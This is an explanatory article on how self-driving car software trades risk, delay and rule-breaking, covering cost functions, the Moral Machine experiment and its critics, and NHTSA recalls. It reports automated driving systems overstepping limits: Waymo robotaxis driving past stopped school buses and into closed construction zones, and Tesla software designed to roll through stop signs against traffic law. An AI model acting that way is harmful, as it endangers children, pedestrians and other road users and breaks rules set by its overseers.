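# Value trade-offs in how self-driving cars drive

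## How a self-driving car chooses a manoeuvre, and where values enter

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates for a sustained part of a trip. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In ordinary driving, the software has to make many small choices, such as whether to wait for a gap or take one, whether to leave a cyclist a metre of room or a metre and a half, and whether to stay behind a parked van or cross a solid line to get round it. Each choice trades one person's time, comfort or safety against another's, usually in amounts too small for anyone to notice on a single trip. Much of the public debate about the ethics of these cars concerns crashes in which the software would have to choose a victim, but such cases are rare.

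Whether a human can correct those choices depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, set out in SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the system can drive wherever a person could). In a Level 2 system, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises and stays responsible. A Level 4 system drives without supervision within a defined area or set of conditions, and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it can no longer continue. A system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, not on how well it performs.

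Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 despite its name, so its driver can brake when the software does something the driver dislikes. The US federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla with the notice *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). NHTSA repeated in the notice that the driver is fully responsible at all times, but the investigation set out to establish whether some of FSD's moves come too suddenly for a driver to prevent them.

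### From sensor data to a trajectory

Most self-driving software grew out of a pipeline of separate stages. The perception stage uses cameras, and in many cars radar and laser scanners, to list objects with their positions and speeds, and to identify the lanes and the colour of the traffic light. The prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It normally keeps several possibilities open, for instance that an oncoming car will very likely go straight on but might turn. The planner takes these forecasts, generates many candidate trajectories (planned paths with a speed at each point) and picks one. A controller converts it into steering and pedal commands, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

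The driving policy is the part of the system that decides what the car does next, given what it perceives. In a pipeline, this is mostly the planner, but errors from earlier stages carry over to it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts this among the main faults of the design. If perception underestimates the speed of an oncoming car, for example, a planner with sound priorities can still pull out in front of it.

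### Scoring the candidates

To compare trajectories the planner needs a common scale, and a cost function provides one. It scores each candidate by adding up weighted penalties, and the lowest total wins. A simple version has four terms:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort) + (w₄ × rule-breaking)

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would cause. Delay is measured in seconds, discomfort might be measured by hard braking or sharp steering, and rule-breaking might be measured by the metres the car drives on the wrong side of a line. The weights w₁ to w₄ convert all four into points on the same scale. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change how the candidates rank.

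Companies seldom publish their cost functions, but researchers do. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes a planner for streets where something blocks the view. The planner adds up penalties for abrupt changes of speed, falling short of the target, closeness to visible obstacles and hidden danger. The hidden-danger penalty multiplies the estimated risk at each point by the square of the car's speed, so it is four times as high when the car passes a blind alley at 40 km/h as at 20 km/h.

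*Learning to Explain While Planning*, another 2026 paper, lists its planner's weights as 2.5 for collision, 1.5 for progress and 0.8 for comfort. These weights mean little unless one knows what a unit of each term is. The collision term has a physical scale of half a metre and the progress term one of five metres, so the ratio of their weights does not show that safety counts for 1.7 times as much as progress.

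A large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty, whereas a constraint rules out every trajectory that breaks some limit, however much time the trajectory would save. Many planners use both. The one in *Mosaic* (2026) first discards trajectories it classes as unsafe and then ranks the rest by a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort, with comfort as little more than a tiebreaker. The cost function in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contains an adjustable penalty proportional to the probability of a collision, plus a second, very large and unadjustable penalty that applies once the probability passes a threshold. This second penalty is meant to work as a constraint.

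It also matters whether a safety limit applies to each manoeuvre or to a total. In *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), training maximises speed and comfort while keeping the total safety cost over the long run below a ceiling. The policy can therefore still make a risky overtaking move if enough safe driving offsets it.

A constraint on collision risk still involves value judgements. A car limited to zero risk could never drive, so somebody has to choose a limit above zero. Below that limit, the planner again trades risk off against other goals.

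### A left turn in numbers

In a country that drives on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. The numbers that follow are invented. Taking the next gap would raise the chance of a serious crash by one in ten million, compared with waiting another 60 seconds for the road to clear.

A policy that takes the gap accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a serious crash to save 60 seconds of waiting. Dividing 60 seconds by that probability gives 600 million seconds, or about 19 years, of waiting per serious crash avoided. A policy's implied exchange rate is the amount of one good it gives up to gain a unit of another, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. Taking this one gap shows only that the policy's rate is at most about 19 years of waiting per crash avoided. Refusing a gap gives a lower bound, and the rate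 lies where the policy switches from waiting to going.

With a written cost function, it is easy to find the point at which the car switches from one manoeuvre to another. In this example, each second of delay adds one point, and comfort and traffic rules are left out for now.

| Weight on one serious crash | Cost of turning now | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million points | 30 | 60 | The car turns |
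| 600 million points | 60 | 60 | A tie |
| 1.2 billion points | 120 | 60 | The car waits |

The car with the highest weight will take this gap if the alternative is to wait more than two minutes. The car with the lowest would accept a gap up to twice as dangerous to save one minute. Suppose getting through the gap takes brisk acceleration, which adds 20 points for discomfort. The tie in the middle row becomes 80 for going against 60 for waiting, so the car waits. A weight that someone set for the passenger's comfort has then changed the risk to an oncoming driver. If the planner instead has a constraint that rejects any manoeuvre adding more than one in twenty million to the chance of a serious crash, the car waits however long the queue behind it grows.

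The stakes on any one trip are negligible. Over ten million such turns, the fleet's passengers would save 19 years in total, at one minute per turn, but we should also expect one additional serious crash, and the victim may well be someone who saved no time.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues at Delft University of Technology ran a similar exercise on a case adapted from a real drive, in which Tesla's software stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where solid lines forbid overtaking. They simulated four trajectories: a tight pass, a medium pass, a wide pass, and staying behind. They scored each from the standpoint of a policymaker who cares about lane discipline, a driver who cares about time, and a cyclist who wants room and does not want a car close behind for long. With equal weights, the tight pass scored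 best and staying behind scored worst. Giving the policymaker more weight made staying behind score best, while giving the cyclist more weight favoured the wide pass. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a small change in the weights changed the choice.

The scoring formulas in that simulation also affect the outcome, along with the weights. The formula for lane discipline still gives a car one metre over the line about 0.82 out of 1, which is a lenient reading of a solid line. The researchers point out that a police officer might see compliance as all or nothing. A formula built on that view would have made every overtaking trajectory score much worse, even with the same weights.

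### Policies with no written weights

A growing share of driving software has no such formula to inspect. In an end-to-end policy, a single neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. It learns to do this from examples, very often recordings of human driving. Tesla builds its system this way. According to Teslarati, a news site, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave the example of a car that must either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He compared such choices to miniature versions of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram. Elluswamy claims that a network trained on human data also learns human values, which would mean engineers don't have to write them down.

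Whatever the network has learned, it accepts some gaps in traffic and rejects others, so its behaviour implies an exchange rate between risk and delay. Researchers can look for this rate by running the network at the same junction in a simulator, varying the gap and the expected wait, and recording where it switches between waiting and going. Suryana and colleagues propose a related method, which infers from the trajectory a system selected the weights that would have led to it. They suggest that regulators could use their framework when approving a vehicle, without access to the maker's source code.

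Inferring values from behaviour in this way is difficult because a car that speeds through a narrow gap may give little weight to avoiding crashes or may have misjudged the speed of the oncoming traffic, and the two look the same from outside. Even the maker may not separate faults of priority from faults of perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which concerns robotaxis that drove at speed into closed motorway construction zones, attributes the behaviour to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. A learned policy also need not have a single exchange rate between crashes and waiting time. It could treat a serious crash as equivalent to 19 years of waiting in a left turn and two years in a lane change, and nothing in its training would force the two figures to match.

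### Where values enter

Values get into a driving policy at several points, and the weights are only the most visible of them.

- Weights set how much of one good the policy gives up for another.
- Thresholds decide when a consideration starts to count. *Mosaic* looks three seconds ahead for collisions, so on that measure a crash that it would predict at four seconds scores the same as no crash.
- The order of rules settles which one gives way when the car cannot obey both.
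- Training data carry the habits of the drivers who produced them.
- Assumptions about other people change what looks safe. If the software assumes that oncoming drivers will brake, it will find more gaps acceptable, and it will be relying on those drivers to make them so.
- User settings, such as a choice between a calmer and a brisker driving style, hand part of the decision to the person in the car, within a range that the maker has fixed.

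People call these values implicit because they follow from technical decisions, and nobody has to state them or even be aware of them. An engineer who raises the delay weight until test cars stop annoying the drivers behind them has also reduced how much delay the car will accept to avoid a crash, probably without working out the new amount. Some of these choices are deliberate, even though the maker has never expressed them as trade-offs.

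A Waymo fault from 2025 shows that such a value can originate outside the planner, in the prediction software. Waymo's software had for some time included a feature to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing sometimes classified themselves as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. In effect, clearing the road now ranked above staying stopped while children might be crossing. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that anyone chose this ranking, which resulted from the change in prediction method.

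### How NHTSA investigates, and how a software recall works

Under US law, the question in such a case is whether the vehicle has a safety defect. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, defines this as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. Software falls under the same test as brakes or steering. The definition sets no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, so a regulator who applies it to a driving policy also makes a value judgement.

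The agency gets information from owners' complaints, the press and the companies themselves. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, with stricter criteria for Level 3 and above than for Level 2. Anyone may also petition the agency to investigate. In September 2026 a petitioner sent it three video links and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

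A full investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move up to a deeper engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 for the analysis, but both can take longer. The agency began a preliminary evaluation of how FSD handles glare and other poor visibility in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis 17 months later (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

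Much of that time goes into getting data from the manufacturer. In the traffic-violation case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) gave Tesla just under seven weeks to hand over complaints, crash timelines, vehicle logs and internal analyses, and to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Failure to respond can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Tesla got more time for some questions, citing, among other reasons, 8,313 records that staff still had to review by hand, according to a log released by NHTSA (2026).

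If the investigators conclude that a defect exists and a panel of agency experts agrees, NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall, and it can later order one. The manufacturer may contest the order in federal court, where NHTSA bears the burden of proof. Few cases get that far, because manufacturers start most recalls themselves.

A safety recall is a formal notice that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect, which the maker must remedy free of charge. For software, the remedy is often an update that the maker sends to the cars remotely, sometimes before the recall. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault in October 2025, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided to conduct a recall on 2 December. Waymo reported that the fault had by then led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In the construction-zone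 case, the company first restricted motorway driving, then decided on the recall on 8 June 2026, and had the new software in every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

A recall can also cover behaviour that a company chose on purpose, as Tesla's 2022 recall of a rolling-stop feature did. But a recall does not result in published figures for how the software weighs one priority against another. Waymo said the remedy in its school-bus recall was software that no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, but it gave no weights or thresholds.

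## The Moral Machine experiment and its critics

Makers of self-driving cars disclose little about how their software weighs priorities, so many researchers have asked the public what the priorities should be. The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2016. Visitors judge dilemmas in which a crash is certain and the only choice is whom the car will harm. The format comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem (1967), in which diverting a runaway tram saves five people but kills one.

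### The experiment

Each scenario on the site shows a self-driving car whose brakes have suddenly failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. In one example from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they find preferable.

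The scenarios varied nine attributes: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, higher or lower social status, fit or less fit, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, and staying on course or swerving. Visitors answered in sessions of 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six attributes (species, number, age, fitness, status and gender) twice each. In every dilemma, the software also randomised whether one group was inside the car, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would survive if the car stayed on course. The team collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

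Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute affects people's choices when several vary at once. For each attribute, they calculated the probability that visitors spared characters with it minus the probability that they spared characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scenario. The difference for youth against old age is 0.49, where zero would mean that age had no effect. One of the two groups always survives, so visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four choices.

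The strongest effects were for sparing humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old. Visitors only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and staying on course over swerving (0.06), according to figures in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair's *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (2024). These values measure how often an attribute tipped the choice. They don't give an exchange rate, such as how many elderly people visitors would sacrifice for one child.

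Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference, and none of them reversed a preference. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, grouped them by the similarity of their nine scores, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
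- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its preferences for the young, for people of higher status, for women and for the fit were stronger, and its preference for humans over pets was weaker.

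People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers, and people in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. Awad and colleagues regard such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, even though the participants were self-selected and were not a representative sample of their countries. They warn policymakers against treating the results as conclusive evidence of what a society wants.

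### A re-test that allowed equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine site who thought that gender should not matter had no way to say so. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray argue that this flaw created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered questions about how to program self-driving cars, one attribute at a time. Some participants could choose only which group to kill, while the others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

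When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but when they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. Similarly, 96.1% saved children over elderly people when they had to choose, but 77.3% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

The figures for gender suggest that a forced choice can magnify a slight preference. In the Moral Machine, where other attributes varied at the same time, the effect of 0.12 implies that women survived in about 56% of the relevant choices. In Bigman and Gray's forced question, the groups differed only in gender, so even someone who thought gender barely mattered had no other basis for choosing.

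In a reply published alongside the re-test, the Moral Machine team argued that the third option was more attractive because it alone left out the word "kill". They suggested that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring age fell to 61.1%, still a majority. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also drew on a different pool of participants.

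The team also had its own unpublished data. After a session, visitors could use sliders to set the importance of each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Of these visitors, 585,531 moved at least one slider. The table compares the results of the three methods.

| Attribute | Effect in the Moral Machine | Share choosing equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study | Most common slider setting |
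|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | 0.51 | 17.9% | Favours more lives |
| Young or old | 0.49 | 61.1% | Favours the young |
| Crossing legally or not | 0.35 | Under 47% | Favours the law-abiding |
| Higher or lower status | 0.35 | 84.7% | Equal |
| Fit or less fit | 0.16 | 88.8% | Equal |
| Women or men | 0.12 | 92.6% | Equal |

The Moral Machine team conceded that visitors' choices about status probably revealed a bias that the visitors themselves would not want a car to act on. The main remaining dispute is over age. Each slider started from a position based on the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves, which would have kept the age slider closer to sparing the young. They also point out that "equal treatment" is ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring personal traits or choosing at random. Almost nobody wants a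 car to choose at random between a larger and a smaller group, because it would kill the larger one half the time.

Bigman and Gray's third study also leaves the question of age unresolved. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% preferred one that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered personal traits. But the question combined age with gender and status, so participants who wanted a car to protect children had to choose one that also favoured the rich.

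### Certain outcomes and uncertain ones

In the Moral Machine's scenarios, it is certain who will die under each choice, and the car can identify everyone perfectly. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say that they made them to keep the project manageable. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) gives such certainty as one of the main reasons not to model the ethics of these cars on the trolley problem. It describes a truck that suddenly veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car has to estimate the truck's weight and speed, whether the truck driver will steer back, how slippery the road is, and whether the man will step clear. Many people might refuse to kill the man for certain but accept a 1% chance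 of killing him to save five others, and standard trolley cases leave out such probabilities.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that decision theory already separates how likely an outcome is from how good or bad it is:

expected value of a manoeuvre = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Keeling argues that dilemma cases help determine what is valuable, which is a separate question from how probable each outcome is. Calculating an expected value is pointless until the values are settled.

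Keeling's approach can handle the example of the truck. Suppose someone thinks it is as bad for the car to kill one bystander as to let ten passengers die. If swerving is certain to kill the bystander, and the five passengers are certain to die if the car stays on course, then swerving is worse (10 against 5). If swerving has only a 1% chance of killing the bystander, it is much better (0.1 against 5).

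But the person's answer to the dilemma would not have revealed the figure of ten. A refusal to swerve shows only that the bystander's death counts at least five times as much, just as a car's refusal of one gap in traffic gives only a bound on its implied exchange rate. A planner needs the figure itself to compare a 1% risk to one person with a 3% risk to another. The formula also assumes that people should weigh a harm in proportion to its probability. A dilemma without risk cannot test that assumption, but Krügel and Uhl's experiments ask about ordinary traffic situations that involve risk.

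### Traits that a car cannot or should not detect

Visitors to the Moral Machine could tell from the pictures who was a business executive and who was homeless, but a car has no such labels. Jaques, a philosopher, points out in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that some artists and cancer researchers dress like homeless people, and that some serial killers wear expensive suits. The categories also don't measure anyone's worth, since a doctor may also be a criminal. Jaques argues that the site steered visitors towards prejudice by giving them little to go on besides these labels. Some of the pictures were also unclear. Furey and Hill (2020) report in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* that when one of them asked relatives to take part, the relatives disagreed about whether a figure with a medical symbol was a doctor or a patient.

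This criticism makes the results on social status unusable and those on fitness hard to use. It weakens the other results much less, since a self-driving car already has to count people, tell them from animals and read traffic lights. Nyholm and Smids think software could perhaps estimate a pedestrian's age with some confidence, but could only guess at their health.

Age is therefore the only strong effect for which the main question is whether the car should use what it can detect. German ethics guidelines from 2017 say it should not. Bigman and Gray add that equal treatment across ages is easy to build, because a car can ignore age or never try to detect it.

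### Rarity

Engineers often complain that dilemma cases hardly ever happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose argument Keeling summarises, argues that they are rare because the car must be unable to avoid a crash and yet have enough control to determine whom it hits. A slow car has that control but can usually stop, while a car going too fast to stop is unlikely to have it. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall goes further and argues that the best response in all such situations is an emergency stop. The Moral Machine's designers had to rule out this obvious response to leave visitors with a choice, so the car's brakes have failed in their scenarios.

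Awad and colleagues answer that nobody knows how often such dilemmas occur, even among human drivers, because drivers who die cannot report one and survivors may not have noticed it. They think society needs to agree on a response however rare the cases are. This is a reason to have some rule, but it doesn't justify the share of attention that dilemmas receive. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that experts who concentrate on the trolley problem overlook design choices with far more moral importance, which only someone who understands how the software learns can see.

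Furey and Hill believe that the attention also leads to avoidable deaths. Earlier work by members of the Moral Machine team had found that people want others to ride in cars that minimise total deaths, but want their own car to protect its passengers. Furey and Hill say the project has led the public to see a conflict between a moral car and one that protects their family, and that the resulting resistance will delay a technology that could prevent many more deaths than it causes. They offer little evidence for this effect. They note that public interest jumped around the project's launch in 2016 and that the project ranked near the top of Google searches on the subject, but they did not measure whether anyone who used the site became more reluctant to ride in a self-driving car.

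The rarity of a dilemma matters less if its purpose is to isolate a moral principle. Keeling compares dilemmas to the ideal gas law, which describes gases that do not exist but helps predict how real ones behave.

Keeling's example is a reply to De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can either brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, which will kill him but save them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks that most people would allow it to brake, which suggests that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The same distinction could arise in ordinary driving, for example when a car can reduce a danger to its own passengers by creating one for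 a cyclist.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also uses a dilemma to reach a practical rule. Lawlor argues that even someone who would divert the tram in a trolley case should conclude that a car must not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle in its path if doing so would put others at risk. The argument rests partly on who is responsible for what on the road, which standard trolley cases leave out.

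This defence supports the way philosophers compare a few similar dilemmas to find the principle that explains why people judge them differently. It lends less support to counting millions of answers. Keeling also gives up the idea of turning answers to dilemmas directly into software. He discusses an algorithm by the philosopher Derek Leben, which would compare everyone's chances of survival and pick the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling accepts that the objection to such schemes is decisive, because a car will not know those chances and a neural network without explicit rules has no obvious place for such an instruction. He sees dilemmas as a way to work out what matters, so that engineers and others can take it into account when designing the car.

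### One act or a policy

A visitor to the Moral Machine judges one crash at a time, but a manufacturer installs the same software in every car. Jaques writes that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", so the right question is what kind of world the rule would create. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars spared people who crossed legally at the expense of jaywalkers, the rule would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. In a similar example from Furey and Hill, a car that cannot stop must hit one of two vehicles, and only one of their occupants is wearing a seat belt. A rule that minimises deaths would penalise people for taking care, because it would direct the car at the person with the belt, who is more likely to survive.

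Nyholm and Smids add that the real decision about what a car should do in a crash happens long before one occurs. It involves people such as engineers, lawyers, regulators and ordinary citizens, who have time to negotiate and can consider anything they think relevant. They must also settle who will bear moral and legal responsibility for a crash, which the trolley problem leaves out by design.

People might have given the same answers if the Moral Machine's questions had been about a policy. When Bigman and Gray asked how to program cars in general, participants who were forced to choose between groups favoured the same ones as visitors to the site. The answers changed when the researchers added an option for equal treatment. Asking about a policy does not seem to be enough to make people think about its long-term effects. Researchers would probably have to describe those effects in the survey,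 for instance by telling participants who would die more often under each rule.

One of Jaques's examples also overstates the case. Jaques writes that a rule favouring children over the elderly would turn supermarket car parks into places where children run about safely while cars veer into old people. But at car park speeds, a car with working brakes can stop for both. The rule would have this effect only if cars constantly had to choose whom to hit. Jaques's general point is stronger for ordinary driving, where one setting can shift a small risk from one group to another on every trip.

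### Popular preference and what is right

Even a perfect survey of people's preferences would not settle whether a car should follow them. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if a similar experiment made people choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. In *The Immoral Machine* (2020), the philosopher John Harris argues that public agreement with a preference does not give anyone the right to program a car to act on it.

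Awad and colleagues largely accept this. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, and that policymakers may reject even the strong preference for sparing children. They argue that policymakers should know what the public thinks, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose priorities offend them.

But members of the project had already gone further in a 2017 paper, which Furey and Hill quote. They used answers from 1.3 million people on the site to train a system for resolving new dilemmas. The system estimates what people would prefer in a given case and combines their preferences in something like a vote. They wrote that it could arguably make credible ethical decisions. The objection applies directly to this system because it has no step at which anyone can reject a popular but unjust answer.

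Himmelreich thinks society needs a political compromise, because people disagree deeply about morality and are unlikely to accept a single moral solution. Keeling agrees that the result must be broadly acceptable, but thinks that if a compromise required cars to act on an immoral principle, that would still be a reason to reject it. On both views, surveys can help to show which rules the public would tolerate, but the case for a rule has to rest on something else.

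### The statistical trolley

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan offer the defence closest to everyday driving. They argue that small manoeuvres can shift deaths between groups of road users when a large fleet repeats them, even if no car ever faces a dilemma. They call this the statistical trolley problem. The bull bar in their title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that can make a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian, although a driver who fits one has not chosen a victim.

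In a hypothetical example, a fleet of self-driving cars overtakes cyclists 500 million times a year, and an average of six cyclists and two car occupants die in these manoeuvres. A software update then makes each car pass 20 centimetres further from the cyclist and closer to oncoming traffic. Cyclist deaths fall to three a year, while deaths among car occupants rise to four. The update changes each person's risk of death on a single pass by less than one in a hundred million, but the engineers could have roughly predicted its effect on yearly deaths.

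This argument avoids most of the objections to dilemma cases. The situation is common, the car does not need to know anything about the cyclist, and the outcome of each pass can be uncertain. The choice is also a policy, as Jaques demands. Awad and colleagues had briefly made a similar point in 2018, writing that cars will need to divide risk among the people on the road even where harm is only possible.

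The Moral Machine's data would still be of little help to an engineer choosing how far a car should stay from a cyclist. The people in the scenarios were all pedestrians or passengers, and the preference between those two groups was among the weakest of the nine measured. The strong preference for saving more lives would support the update, because total deaths fall from eight to seven. But the engineer could not use it to decide what to do if the update saved two cyclists and killed two car occupants, or how much delay to accept for a further reduction in deaths.

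### Common ground and proposed replacements

Nyholm (2023) notes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that philosophers still disagree about whether the comparison with the trolley problem helps. In practice, the two sides differ less than their papers' titles suggest. Nyholm and Smids accept that trolley cases are useful for some theoretical purposes, and Keeling accepts that they cannot give a complete answer. The Moral Machine team and its critics also agree that real cars act under uncertainty, that a car should not rank people by social status, and that dividing risk among road users is an ethical matter even when nobody is certain to die. It would therefore make sense to study people's judgements about ordinary traffic directly.

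In *Moral Judgment in Realistic Traffic Scenarios* (2023), Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević object that trolley cases cannot deal with low-stakes situations and leave out the driver's character and intentions. They propose that participants experience everyday traffic scenes in virtual reality and judge what a driver does. The scenes follow a model in which a moral judgement combines assessments of the agent, the deed and its consequences. Researchers can vary the three separately, for example by showing a well-meaning driver who breaks a rule without causing harm. This would help show whether people object to the rule-breaking itself or to the danger it creates, which counting victims cannot do.

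In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas and colleagues propose testing the car instead of polling the public. They observe that licensing authorities presume that a human who passes a driving test has enough common sense to behave acceptably in situations the test did not cover. That presumption is not yet justified for a self-driving car. They would still use dilemmas to learn about a driver from how it handles a difficult situation, but would change the premises to fit real roads and make these tests part of the examination on road rules. Somebody would still have to decide which behaviour passes. An examiner who fails a car for waiting too long at a junction, or for passing a cyclist too closely, is setting a limit on the trade-off between delay and risk.

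## Rolling stops: law-breaking by design and the recalls

US traffic law requires drivers to stop completely at a stop sign, even when the junction is empty, though many only slow to walking pace. In October 2020 Tesla released software designed to do the same. The company withdrew the feature in early 2022 after NHTSA raised questions, and its recall filing is a rare public record of the conditions under which a maker let its cars break the law.

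### Seven conditions

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars with FSD Beta, the test version of FSD. At an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign, the software could drive the car through at 0.1 to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if seven conditions held. Otherwise, the car stopped fully. Tesla listed the conditions without explaining them, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

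| Condition for rolling through | Value judgement it implies |
|---|---|
| The driver's profile settings allow it | The person in the car may accept a risk on behalf of people outside it |
| The junction is an all-way stop | Rolling is tolerable where cross traffic must stop too, so that other drivers share the work of avoiding a crash |
| The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | The time saved is worth the risk of a slow impact but not of a faster one |
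| The software detects no relevant moving cars near the junction | Breaking the rule is acceptable if it takes nobody's turn |
| It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction | The car owes people outside cars a full stop, even if they are standing still |
| Visibility is sufficient | Failing to see anyone is no excuse if the view is poor |
| Every road into the junction has a limit of 30 mph or less | Where other traffic may be fast, a mistake could be too severe to risk |

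All seven conditions had to hold, so a nearby cyclist ruled out a rolling stop no matter how much time it would save. When they did hold, saving time took priority over obeying the sign. The words "relevant", "near" and "sufficient" imply further thresholds, which Tesla did not publish.

Rolling stops saved little time. A car that brakes and accelerates at a gentle 2 metres per second squared loses about 1.3 seconds by slowing from 5.6 mph to a stop and speeding up again, plus the time it stands still. Assuming a total of two seconds and the left-turn example's rate of 600 million seconds of waiting per serious crash avoided, rolling through would be worthwhile only if it added less than one in 300 million to the chance of a serious crash.

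Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the feature, but this record is too short to show that the risk of a serious crash was below one in 300 million rolling stops. As a rule of thumb, showing that with 95% confidence takes about 900 million rolling stops without a serious crash. If every recalled car had rolled through ten junctions a day from the feature's release until the filing, the total would have been about 250 million. The true number must be far lower because, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, only a few thousand cars had FSD Beta until the end of September 2021. Human drivers were also supervising, and may have braked when the software made a mistake.

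### Chill, Average and Assertive

The profile settings in the first condition date from October 2021, when Tesla released version 10.3 of FSD Beta. Its release notes, published by Not a Tesla App, describe profiles that let drivers control "behaviors like rolling stops". The three profiles were called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021), the choice also affected lane changes, how the car followed others, when it left the passing lane and how it responded to yellow lights. A single setting therefore affected both driving style and compliance with traffic law.

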